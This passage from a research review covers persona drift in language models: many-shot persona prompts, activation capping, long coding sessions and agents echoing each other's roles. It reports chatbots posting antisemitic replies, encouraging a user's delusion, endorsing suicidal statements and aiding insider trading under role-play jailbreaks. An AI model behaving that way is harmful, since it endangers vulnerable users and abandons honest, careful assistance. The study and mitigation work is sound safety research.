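A model could produce most of these results without adopting a character. It might infer a rule that connects the questions to the answers and apply it to the next question. The yes-or-no tests exclude the simplest rule, always giving the same answer, because the persona's answer was yes for half of the statements and no for the other half. But the model could still match the psychopath or nihilist by reversing the Assistant's usual answer.

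Another experiment by Bigelow and colleagues strengthens this objection. They showed Llama 3.1 8B sentences from financial news with systematically swapped labels, so that good news might count as neutral, for example. The model needed more examples than for the personas, but the formula again predicted its answers well, with a correlation of 0.96. Because a relabelling rule has no voice or traits, the good fit is evidence that examples add up in a regular way, but it doesn't show whether the model has adopted a character or learned a rule.

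Liu and colleagues provide evidence for both readings. When they asked Gemini to continue in the style of the harmful text, misaligned replies rose from 3.9% to 52.3% if the text was a log of an assistant's replies, and from 0% to 68.0% if it was a set of document excerpts. So the model did not need to mistake the harmful text for its own earlier words. When safe answers replaced the harmful ones, the same request produced no misaligned replies. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following would explain all of these results.

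Grok responded differently. Liu and colleagues put the harmful answers in either earlier assistant turns or tool output, again with a request to continue. Grok gave misaligned replies 35.2% of the time for finance and 19.0% for sports when the answers were in assistant turns, but less than 2% of the time when they were in tool output. For Gemini, the placement made almost no difference. For Grok, at least, it matters who appears to have given the earlier answers, which would be expected if the model uses them to infer which character it is speaking as.

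A system message telling Gemini to treat the harmful text as untrusted evidence removed the effect in four tests, reducing misaligned replies from 40–56% to none out of 105 in each test. Like the warning in the 2024 experiments, the message leaves the examples in the prompt. It might work by making the examples irrelevant to who the model speaks as, or the model might just be following an instruction.

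Some failures with long prompts may occur without the model adopting a character or copying a pattern. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that prompt length mattered more than the content of the examples in several Llama and Qwen models, though their main prompts also asked the model to play a role.

The clearest sign that a model has adopted a character is that it shows a trait the examples do not contain. For instance, it may give reckless advice about loneliness after examples about finance, although it could also be following a broad rule such as "give reckless advice". Biographical facts give better evidence. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found that the more first-person facts Llama 3.3 70B received about an unnamed historical figure, the more often it answered questions about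 its own name and birthplace as that person. The model could not have copied the name from the earlier answers, because none of them contained it.

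## Which conversations draw a model away from the assistant?

A model can stop acting as the Assistant even when nobody asks it to play a character or fills the prompt with examples of one. Researchers use the term "persona drift" for a model's gradual movement away from the persona it started a conversation with. Companies reported something like it in public chatbots before anyone measured it in models' activations.

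### Bing and Grok

In February 2023, Microsoft began testing a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. After the first week, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or give replies that did not fit its "designed tone". Microsoft suggested this happened because very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the tone of the person asking. It said this took a lot of prompting, so most users would not encounter it.

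In a follow-up post, Microsoft announced a limit of five turns per chat, counting a question and its reply as one turn. After the fifth turn, the software cleared the conversation, so the next chat began without the earlier text. According to the company, most people found their answer within five turns, and only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, changed its voice much faster. In July 2025, it posted antisemitic replies on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update that brought back outdated instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. Through experiments, xAI traced the behaviour to three instructions, which told Grok not to fear offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone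 and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and stay engaging. As a result, Grok went along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused.

Microsoft and xAI each concluded that their chatbot had copied the tone of the people it was talking to. Microsoft's Bing did so mainly in long conversations, while xAI's Grok had instructions to do it. xAI's explanation has more support because it is based on experiments, whereas Microsoft only said what it believed. But both companies were explaining their own failures, and neither account shows what happened inside the model.

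### Four subjects and up to 15 turns

Lu and colleagues measured drift in conversations where one language model played the user and another replied with no system prompt. The conversations covered four subjects: help with code, help with writing, therapy-like talk about the user's feelings, and philosophical discussion of AI. For each subject, the researchers wrote five user personas, such as a graduate student struggling with perfectionism and an artist who treats chats with AI as joint world-building. Each persona had 20 topics, which gave 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long.

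The researchers tested the same Gemma, Qwen and Llama models as in the character map. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 took turns playing the users, so that the results would not depend on one model's behavior, and people read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural. The researchers measured each reply's position on the Assistant Axis, where a lower value is further from the default Assistant.

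In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but mostly stayed in the Assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved much further from the Assistant. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing conversations, probably because some users asked for a particular creative voice. Llama drifted most when the subject was AI's inner life.

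When Lu and colleagues repeated the measurement with the first component of their character map, the values fell over time in some therapy-like and philosophical conversations and were low from the start in others. In some writing conversations, the values started low and rose.

The simulated users had instructions to be brief, skip politeness and evoke "interesting persona behavior" from the other model. These instructions were the same for every topic, so they can't easily explain why philosophy caused more drift than coding. Real users who aren't trying to provoke such behavior might cause less drift.

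### What the latest message predicts

To find out what moved the models, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings, here vectors that represent the meaning of a whole message. They then used ridge regression, a linear method that keeps its weights small, to predict the model's position on the axis in the next reply:

position in the reply ≈ w · e + c

Here e is the embedding of the message, and w and c are weights and a constant fitted to the data. The embedding of the latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

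These results are consistent because the change in position also depends on where the model was before. Suppose a request for code puts a model at 10 on the axis and a confession of grief puts it at 2. The model ends up at 2 after a confession either way, but the confession moves it by −8 if it follows a request for code and by 0 if it follows another confession.

As a rough calculation, suppose that messages explain 65% of the variation in position, the rest is random, and the effects of consecutive messages have a correlation of 0.55. The latest message would then explain about 10% of the variation in the change in position, which is close to the real figure.

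Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. Their regression can't fully separate these two effects, because messages in the same conversation resemble each other. Someone who writes about grief in one message has probably written about it in the previous three, so the latest message also reflects the earlier ones. A stronger test would put the same message after different conversations.

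The researchers also grouped similar messages and looked at which groups came before the highest and lowest positions.

| Messages that kept models near the Assistant | Messages that moved models away |
|---|---|
| Tasks with clear limits, such as making a checklist | Pressure to reflect on itself and stop hedging |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe what its experience is like |
| Requests to edit or refine a text | Requests to write in a specific voice |
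| Practical how-to questions | Disclosures of emotional vulnerability |

Requests for help with writing can keep a model near the Assistant or move it away. Asking for a less "buzzwordy" sentence kept it near, while asking for a text to feel rougher and more ironic moved it away. The kind of speaker the reply requires seems to matter more than the subject. Describing what an experience is like requires a speaker who has experiences, unlike writing a checklist, which almost anyone could do.

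Emotional disclosures fit this explanation less well, because we might expect a model to answer a distressed user as a therapist, and therapists are close to the Assistant (steering base models towards the Assistant produced more of them). The models may instead have begun to write as a friend or confidant. In Gemma-3-4B, one of the features behind Immersive Simulation Mode was also active more often when users were stressed or angry.

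### Conversations that became harmful

Lu and colleagues examined several conversations in detail, in which a person or another model played the user. In one, the user kept insisting that Qwen was conscious. Qwen hedged at first, but its position on the axis fell as the user pushed back. When the user mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen replied, "You're touching the edges of something real". In another conversation, a user withdrew from other people after a traumatic experience, and Qwen promised to stay with them forever without encouraging them to talk to anyone else. In a third, Llama endorsed a user's suicidal statements instead of treating them as an emergency.

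These conversations show what can go wrong, but they don't show how often it happens. The fall in position also doesn't prove that drift caused the harmful replies, because a reply that encourages a delusion would look unlike the Assistant regardless of its cause.

Ordinary questions can also bring a model back. In one case, a jailbreak made Qwen play an information broker who helped with insider trading. Qwen moved further from the Assistant when the user asked about the broker's background, and closer when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough explanations, Qwen was back in the Assistant's range. In half of the runs, it then refused to help with a fake passport, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical questions. The default Assistant would refuse this request almost every time, so the earlier role-play probably still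 had some effect.

### Long coding sessions

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found persona drift in programming, where Lu and colleagues had seen little. They collected 57 real sessions, mostly programming, from 29 people who used the agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. Their main comparison of models used one Claude Code session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 steps.

At 12 points in the session, the researchers copied the transcript so far, asked a model to set the coding aside and answer an unrelated question, and then discarded the copy. This kept one question from affecting the answers to later ones. They also asked each question after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored how much each answer sounded like the Assistant, from 0 to 3, without knowing which text had come before it. The measure of drift is the difference:

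drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

The main results come from five questions about the model as a programmer, such as which programming language it likes best. Of 23 models from 10 organisations, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points, the gap ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B. After filler, Claude Sonnet 4.5 began its answer by saying it had no personal preferences. At one point in the real session, it simply chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant".

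The table shows the gap for different kinds of question, averaged over six of the models that drifted.

| Kind of question | Example | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "What is your name?" | 0.09 |
| Experience | "Do you ever get tired?" | 0.40 |
| Preference | "What's your favorite book?" | 0.42 |
| The model as a programmer | "What kind of code do you find most beautiful?" | 0.61 |
| Relationship with the user | "Are we friends?" | 0.63 |

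The models hardly changed their answers about who they were, but they spoke more freely about tastes, experiences and relationships. On factual questions, such as the capital of France, 21 of 22 models showed no gap.

A low-scoring answer can still be good. The scoring counts a model that denies having preferences as fully Assistant-like, although a developer might want an assistant that can name a favourite language. The scoring also makes a near-zero gap between the two texts hard to interpret. Llama 3.3 70B scored about 2.6 with either text, so it stayed reserved throughout, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.9 with either, so it was not very reserved to begin with.

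The size of the gap also depends on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 had an average gap of 0.17 according to the main judge, but five judges gave averages from −0.12 to 0.17. The judges agreed better on which models drifted more. In September 2026, the researchers added newer models and found gaps of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. Some recent models therefore still drift in this way, though others hardly do.

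Ding and colleagues also looked for practical harms. They told models to output one command and nothing else, then compared the length of the replies after a real session and after filler. Across three sessions, the typical reply from Opus 4.1 was 7 to 10 times as long after the real session as after filler, and the typical reply from Haiku 4.5 was 1.5 to 2.8 times as long. Yet Haiku had one of the largest drift gaps and Opus 4.1 had none, so the longer replies seem to be a partly separate effect of the session rather than a result of the change in persona. In another test, the real session helped models choose the right details for their next tool call, probably because it contained relevant file names and error messages.

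### Why the two studies disagree about coding

Session length is the most obvious difference, but the 15 turns after which Lu and colleagues stopped would have been enough for both Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 to show drift in the recorded sessions. Ding and colleagues counted each user or assistant message as a step, so 15 turns equal 30 steps. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step, and Sonnet 4.6's gap grew from 0.04 after five steps to 0.68 after 25.

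The gap did not grow afterwards either. Across the 57 sessions, it was slightly smaller in the last third than in the first. In long sessions, the software also compacts the conversation by replacing older parts with a summary. The average gap changed by only −0.03 across 169 compactions, so drift did not build up before a compaction or disappear after one.

Any earlier text may have some effect, even if it is meaningless. In a separate set of controls with Sonnet 5, the gap was 0.20 between the real session and placeholder text, but 0.68 between the real session and no earlier text. Most of the difference from a fresh chat therefore also appeared after placeholder text. The main drift gap excludes this effect because it compares the real session with placeholder text.

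Other kinds of drift can build up within a session. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) reports on functional, boundary and process drift in 449 sessions with a voice assistant for older adults. These categories seem to concern the assistant's task and limits more than its persona. In sessions on physical wellness, the share of the assistant's turns showing such drift rose from 3% at the start to 38% between 60% and 70% of the way through.

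The two studies also differ in who wrote the earlier replies. In Lu and colleagues' coding conversations, each model continued from its own replies. In Ding and colleagues' main test, all 23 models read a Claude transcript presented as their own earlier work. If models treat earlier replies as evidence of who is speaking, they should pick up some of Claude's manner. Consistent with this, Claude Code transcripts caused about twice as much drift as Codex transcripts in the same model. But the sessions also differed in users and tasks, so the transcripts' style may not be the reason.

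The particular history seems to matter little, because shuffled sessions and unrelated real sessions caused about as much drift as the original. Imitation can't easily explain the gap in Sonnet 4.5 after a single step, because the transcript then had at most one reply to imitate. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the 23 models drift over sessions they produced themselves.

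Differences in what the studies measured probably explain more of the disagreement. Lu and colleagues measured activations while models answered coding questions. Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask models about themselves, the kind of question that moved models away from the Assistant in Lu and colleagues' study. The question alone cannot cause the gap, since the models answered the same question after filler. But a coding session could change how a model talks about itself without changing how it explains a bug, just as it left the answer about the capital of France unchanged.

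Both studies tested Qwen 3 32B, so the choice of models doesn't explain their disagreement about this one. Its replies stayed near the Assistant in coding conversations, but in the recorded sessions it had an average drift gap of 0.47, with a positive gap in all 57. Ding and colleagues also found that the recorded session lowered its position on the Assistant Axis compared with a fresh chat. When they steered Qwen back towards the Assistant, its position recovered but its score fell by 0.24. The score and the axis therefore measure at least partly different things. However, the researchers steered only one layer and did not check whether steering made the replies less fluent.

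### Limiting movement along the axis

Lu and colleagues developed a way to prevent drift called activation capping. Constant steering pushes every activation towards the Assistant, while capping changes only those that fall below a chosen threshold. At each capped layer, it applies the formula

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest value allowed for h · v. If h · v is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. Otherwise, the minimum is zero and h stays the same.

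For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8), h = (1, 2) and τ = 3. The activation's position on the axis is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, which is 0.8 below τ. Capping adds 0.8v and gives (1.48, 2.64), whose position is 3. Capping doesn't change the part of the activation at right angles to the axis, so the model can keep any information it holds there.

To choose the threshold τ, the researchers measured 912,000 responses from the Assistant and other characters and tried four values. The best compromise between safety and ability was the 25th percentile, the value that a quarter of the responses fell below. They report that this was close to the Assistant's average position, so capping must also affect many ordinary replies, because some of the Assistant's own activations will fall below its average. Capping worked best when applied to several layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama.

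On 1,100 role-play jailbreaks, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the research gives a lower figure of roughly 50%. The researchers chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on the same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so the benefit could be smaller on new ones. If 65% to 88% of the jailbreaks worked before capping, as in the earlier tests of these models, a 60% reduction would still leave 26% to 35% working.

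Capping also gives better evidence than a correlation that drift contributes to harm, because it tests whether changing the activations along the axis changes the behaviour. When Lu and colleagues replayed the conversations about delusion, isolation and suicide with the same user messages, the capped models gave safer replies. Qwen no longer encouraged the user's theory about its consciousness, and Llama treated the suicidal statements as signs of serious distress. Real users would have responded to the safer replies, however, so the conversations might have gone differently.

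*Where is the Mind?* (2026) used capping to test whether a persona stays active between replies. It replayed a conversation in which Qwen takes on a persona called Aura, and capped the activations only while Qwen was writing. This kept Qwen's replies close to the Assistant, but its position on the axis while reading the user's messages was much the same with and without capping. The model therefore does not seem to hold its persona steadily through the user's turn. It may recover the persona at the next reply by using attention to retrieve information from earlier replies. This would explain how a persona can last through a conversation even though the latest message strongly influences the model's position. However, the test covered only one conversation.

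### A short reminder

Capping requires access to a model's activations. Ding and colleagues tried a remedy that needs only an ordinary chat interface. They inserted two exchanges, about 78 tokens in total, once between the session and the question. In one, the user reminds the model that it is an AI with no aesthetic preferences, no continuity between sessions and no opinions about the user, and the model acknowledges this. The other demonstrates how to output a single command without explanation.

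The reminder raised nearly every model's score close to the maximum. In Sonnet 4.5, its effect had not weakened after 20 further turns. For Sonnet 5, the researchers compared the reminder with other insertions.

| Text added to the conversation | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Similar exchanges on unrelated matters, such as unit conversion | 1.90–2.16 |
| The reminder with its demonstration | 2.91 |
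| The same instructions twice, without a demonstration | 2.99 |

Any short, orderly exchange helped somewhat, and the reminder's content accounted for most of the remaining improvement. In four Claude models, the reminder also worked better as a recent user message (average scores of 2.77 to 3.00) than in the system prompt (2.50 to 2.85).

The reminder tells the model to deny having preferences, and the judge gives high scores to answers that do. These scores therefore don't show that the reminder restored the original persona. Opus 4.1 scored 0.88 after filler and 2.77 with the reminder, so it became far more reserved than in the comparison condition. The reminder seems to make the model reserved whether or not it has drifted.

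The exchange about unit conversion improved compliance with output formats almost as much as the reminder did, so this benefit was not specific to persona either. Sonnet 5 followed four strict formats 82% of the time without an insertion, 90% with the reminder and 89% with the unit conversion exchange. Ding and colleagues therefore describe the reminder as a general aid to compliance rather than a specific cure for drift.

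### When the user wants a character

Neither group tested how its remedy affects role-play that a user wants. The four benchmarks used to test capping do not include fiction or acting, and the tests of the reminder cover only drift and output formats.

Capping would probably make some characters less convincing. Requests for a specific voice are among the messages that move a model down the axis, and capping prevents much of that movement. In the conversation about insider trading, the capped Qwen still accepted the broker role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. That helps against a jailbreak, but a novelist may need a broker who is willing to break the law in the story.

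The cap also limits distance from the Assistant whatever the character is like, so it might restrain an angel as much as a demon.

The reminder could interfere in a different way, because a model that follows it literally might have Shakespeare deny having a favourite play, or a companion character deny having any opinion of the user. A developer can leave the reminder out or limit it to the model's own voice. A user may be able to override the reminder with a later request, but cannot change a cap on activations that way. A developer could switch capping off for fiction, but the software would then have to distinguish a novelist's request from a jailbreak presented as a story.

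## Why do assigned characters wear off in long conversations?

An assigned character can fade even when the user wants to keep it and no developer intervenes. A model told to speak as a pirate may sound much like the Assistant after fifty messages. Emotional and philosophical conversations cause the opposite drift, away from the Assistant. When a model talks with another model, it may instead take on the other model's role. Researchers have suggested three main causes: the model attends less to its instructions as the conversation gets longer, post-training pulls it back to its default character, or it imitates its partner.

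### Drift within eight rounds

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chat model talk to each other for eight rounds, with one message from each copy per round. The copies had different system prompts, so one might have to reply in French while the other had to be joyful. To test the French speaker in the fifth round, the researchers replaced its partner's fifth message with a set question, such as what it would do as a tourist in London. A short program then estimated the probability that the answer was in French. The researchers wrote 100 system prompts, covering characters, languages, answer formats and facts to remember, each with a program to score the answers from 0 to 1.

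Over 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its own system prompt less and less as the conversations went on. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it had never seen. For example, a model told to speak French might gradually become joyful like its partner. GPT-3.5 was more stable, but its score still dropped by 10%. Drift also occurred when the partner had no system prompt, so it doesn't require a competing instruction.

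### Attention to the system prompt

Li and colleagues suspected that the system prompt loses influence because the model attends to it less. Each time a model produces a token, every attention head spreads weights that add up to 1 over the tokens so far. The researchers added up the weights on the system prompt:

π(t) = α(t,1) + α(t,2) + … + α(t,s)

Here α(t,i) is the weight on token i after the model has read t tokens, and s is the length of the system prompt. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 50-token prompt would receive 10% of it after 500 tokens and 5% after 1,000, with a smooth decline in between. In the plotted head, the share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies.

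One proposed explanation is geometric. In a simplified model, the vectors for the language model's own text stay in a narrow cone around those for the system prompt. The conversation partner's text can point in other directions, which widens the cone, so the prompt's vectors account for a smaller part of it. The simplified model omits important parts of a real one, so it can suggest a possible cause but not confirm it.

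The measurement is also limited. The plot covers one attention head in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 over 12 conversations, while the main drift result comes from the 70-billion-parameter version. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they observed "merely the co-occurrence" of drift and attention decay.

They then tried to reduce drift by increasing attention to the system prompt. Their method, split-softmax, replaces the prompt's share of attention, π, with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights to compensate. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and every other weight falls by about a sixth. Llama 2 70B followed its prompts better with this change but did worse on a test of general knowledge. For the same loss on that test, split-softmax worked at least as well as repeating the system prompt during the conversation.

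However, split-softmax did better than repetition in the early rounds and worse in the later ones. A remedy for lost attention should do best later, when the model has lost more of it. Because split-softmax raises attention throughout the conversation, its results show that attention to a prompt helps a model follow it, but not that declining attention causes the drift.

Later work has extended the hypothesis but not settled it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites Robinette and colleagues, who found that several kinds of model follow instructions less well as conversations grow, and who reduced the problem by adding a separate attention pathway for instructions. It also cites Patel and colleagues, who argue that attention has no mechanism for strengthening a model's focus on its task as distracting text builds up. The system role also weakens with distance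 from the start of the input, which supports the hypothesis, but a decline with length would be consistent with the other causes too.

### A hundred rounds in character

When two models talk, a longer conversation also exposes each model to more of what its partner says. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by using user messages written in advance. The researchers had seven models, including Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, play eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. Each dialogue had more than 100 rounds. In some dialogues, the user asked about the character, such as what its favourite book was. In others, the user made practical requests taken from real conversations, such as asking for a shortbread recipe. At ten points in each dialogue, the researchers added test questions to a copy of the conversation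 so far.

The characters faded in both kinds of dialogue, but more in those with practical requests, even when the researchers controlled for the number of tokens. The dialogues fit within the models' context limits, so the persona description was still in the input.

As the characters faded, the models behaved increasingly as they would without a persona, rather than erratically. On a personality test, their answers moved from the character's traits towards the default model's. The researchers also looked for combinations of words that distinguished models with a persona from the same models without one. Early on, "Magnificent" was typical of Gemini as the boastful Gaston, while "As an AI" was typical of Gemini without a persona. By the final round, the number of distinguishing patterns had fallen by 41%, so the characters had faded considerably but not disappeared.

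This change made the models safer in one respect. At first, they answered more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones in character than they did without a persona. As the dialogue went on, they refused more of the harmful requests and moved closer to how they behaved without a persona. For example, Gemma playing Lestat initially answered a question about causing pain, but refused it after 102 rounds. When the dialogue was about the character, the models also came to refuse more harmless requests. Gemma playing another character first helped to plan a massacre scene for a television show, but later refused.

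Models assigned a character also followed general instructions less well than the default model. In dialogues about the character, this gap closed as the character faded. With practical requests, their answer quality rose and then fell, but it also fell in the default model, so conversation length has some effects unrelated to the character. Larger models kept their characters better, though even the largest showed significant fading.

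These results are hard to explain if a model infers who is speaking from its earlier replies, because a hundred replies from Lestat should be strong evidence that the next one is his too. Practical requests might weaken that evidence, since a shortbread recipe from Lestat may read much like anyone else's. But the character also faded when the conversation was about him. Perhaps each reply is slightly less in character than the one before, so the evidence gradually changes.

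### Repeating the instructions

If a character fades because its description is far back in the conversation, repeating the description should bring it back. Leins and colleagues tested this in 1,200 conversations with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who told a friend about a day at school. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four language models rated how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms, for a total score of 0 to 54.

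Without any reminder, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The table compares five ways of slowing the decline.

| Text the model received | When | Final score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder | Three fixed times | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | After detected drift | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona description | Three fixed times | 13.2 | 35% |
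| Full persona description | After detected drift | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction about specific behaviours | After detected drift | 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for drift before intervening gave no overall advantage. The scores crossed the threshold so often that the versions that waited usually intervened at least as often as the fixed schedule did.

The content of the text mattered more. For the specific instructions, another model compared the student's current symptoms with those at the start of the conversation, then wrote two to four sentences about what to show more or less of. This comparison used the same 18 symptoms as the final scores, so the instructions may have improved the scores more than the portrayal. The score also measures stability rather than accuracy, so a poor portrayal that never changed would count as stable.

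The software showed each reminder to the model for only one reply, so on the fixed schedule the student had a reminder for only 3 of 14 replies. When the reminder was the full description, the average score rose by 0.8 points over intervals with a reminder and fell by 5.2 over intervals without one, although the intervals without one included the steep decline at the start. The models could evidently still play the student when the description was nearby.

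However, distance from the description cannot be the whole problem, because the specific instructions worked much better than the repeated description despite being no closer to the reply. Leins and colleagues suggest that a model may retain a description and still fail to turn it into behaviour that suits the situation. For example, "You are easily distracted" doesn't specify what the student should do when a friend asks about homework.

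### When the customer becomes the seller

In conversations between AI agents, a model can adopt its partner's role entirely. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) measured this failure, which they call echoing, in negotiations over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. A customer agent and a seller agent each had private goals and tools, and could see only each other's messages. The researchers paired 22 versions of the customer, which differed in model and reasoning effort, with three sellers, producing 66 configurations and more than 2,500 conversations. They used GPT-4o to look for messages that fit the other agent's role better than the speaker's. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150 conversations.

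In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a customer booking a hotel room, and GPT-5 played the receptionist. GPT-5 offered a king room with breakfast and late checkout for $145, or $140 if the customer confirmed immediately. Gemini accepted the lower price and gave the guest's name as John Smith. After GPT-5 confirmed the booking and listed its details, Gemini began speaking as a receptionist too and addressed GPT-5 by the guest's name. It replied, "You are all set, Mr. Smith!", repeated the details and added, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!"

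By then, the booking was already complete. In a car sale, the customer switched roles during the negotiation. The seller wanted $35,500, plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer, speaking like a dealer, offered to include the camera for a total of $35,000, and the seller agreed. Echoing saved this customer $1,000, but an agent that argues for the wrong side could also lose money. About 93% of all the conversations ended in a completed deal, so a test that checks only for completion would miss the problem.

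Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the kind of sale. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but 17% of supply negotiations, while the two Llama 3.1 models averaged about 10%. Models that reasoned before replying echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% without reasoning, and more reasoning effort made no difference. Telling the customer to represent only its own interests helped some models but not Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest rates. The figures also depend on the judge. Four judge models flagged between 28% and 46% of the same sample, and GPT-4o, which judged the main results, flagged the fewest, so those results may be too low.

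Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. Shekkizhar and colleagues relate this to the length of the conversation, but conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so the switch tended to come near the end, when a seller confirms the purchase in standard phrases that are easy to copy. Adding several turns of small talk before the negotiation could separate the effect of length from that of the stage of the sale. If the stage matters, echoing should then start later.

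The most successful remedy required each reply to have two fields, one for the agent's role and one for its message. The software passed on only the message. Echoing fell to 9% in the GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The researchers did not test the remedy on the Gemini models, so this result is not a fall from 70% to 9%.

Another remedy that failed was to have the software add the agent's role description to the agent's own previous message every few turns. The model began writing the description into its replies, apparently because it treated the addition as part of how it normally wrote. In one case, the description appeared directly below a message in which the customer spoke as the hotel.

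Models playing customers echoed more than models playing sellers. Shekkizhar and colleagues attribute this to post-training, which teaches models to serve customers but rarely to play them. If so, a model playing a customer that asks "Is there anything else I can assist you with today?" may be returning to the Assistant character rather than imitating the hotel. But the comparison is uneven, because the researchers tested far fewer sellers and chose models that echoed relatively little.

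### Marking each speaker's own words

An agent might also echo because it misreads who said what. Two chat models can't both be the assistant in a single transcript, so the software has to relabel the conversation for each. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, compared a standard transcript with one that marked each agent's own lines as "self" and the other's as "partner". They tested nine pairings of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus, with one agent playing a client with a problem and the other playing the person the client talked to.

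Human reviewers found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with the standard transcript, depending on the pairing, and in none with the new labels. A language model judge still flagged 3% to 24% of the conversations with the new labels. Persona drift, measured by changes in the client's answers about its values, emotions and motivation, decreased only slightly. Clear labels seem to help an agent keep track of which speaker it is, but they don't fully preserve its character.

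Mislabelling is unlikely to explain all echoing. The software Shekkizhar and colleagues used appears to have correctly placed each agent's own messages in the assistant role, yet echoing was still common.

One conversation that Luo and Laban describe also raises doubts about the other explanations. A client felt overwhelmed by financial planning, and the other speaker suggested setting some goals. The client then asked, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" This was only the client's second message, which is very early for attention to have decayed. Later the client offered emotional support, although the other speaker had instructions not to sound therapeutic. The client's supportive tone resembles the default Assistant's at least as much as the other speaker's.

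### Where two models settle

Models also influence each other's manner when neither has a detailed character to play. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each message into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, which left mostly differences in style and argument. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final messages ended up in a different region of the embedding space from other models' messages, whatever the topic and whether or not the copies had sides to defend. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors. Claude Haiku, for example, often commented on the conversation itself, while Grok was the most argumentative.

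They then paired different models and measured how much closer their final messages came:

contraction = 1 − (distance when paired / distance when each debates its own copy)

If two models end up 10 units apart after debating their own copies and 7.6 after debating each other, the contraction is 24%. Contraction averaged 23.6% over 17 pairs and ranged from −1.3% to 68%, so partners usually became more alike but kept much of their own manner. Some of the contraction may reflect shared content, because paired models answer the same arguments while the copies are in separate debates.

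When debating another model, GPT-4.1 nano moved an average of 67% of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, while Claude Haiku moved 27%. Chance probably inflates both figures. If a model's debate with its own copy happens to end unusually far from the partner's usual endpoint, its debate with the partner will tend to end closer even if the partner has no influence. Changes in specific habits are clearer evidence of imitation. For example, models commented on the conversation more when they debated Claude Haiku than when they debated their own copies.

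Gemini, GPT and Qwen models also tended to become more neutral whichever side they were assigned to defend, while Grok kept a strong position. Models sometimes became more alike in style without agreeing.

Ko and Geiping also recount Anthropic's report on conversations between pairs of Claude Opus 4 models. In more than 90% of them, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanging symbols, which Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" attractor. One proposed explanation is that each copy imitates the other's tendencies and slightly strengthens them. If so, a model's default tendencies and imitation can together move it far from the ordinary Assistant.

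### Separating the three causes

The causes are easier to compare in terms of the odds that a model speaks as its assigned character and not as the Assistant. Adapting the formula for many-shot prompting gives

log odds = b + wS + E

Here b is the starting preference from post-training, S is the evidence from the persona instructions, w is the weight the model gives them, and E is the evidence from the conversation. Suppose b = −6, S = 10, w = 1 and E = 0. The log odds are 4, so the character has a probability of 98%. If attention decay lowers w to 0.5, the log odds fall to −1 and the probability to 27%. The log odds also fall to −1 if w stays at 1 but a series of practical requests lowers E to −5.

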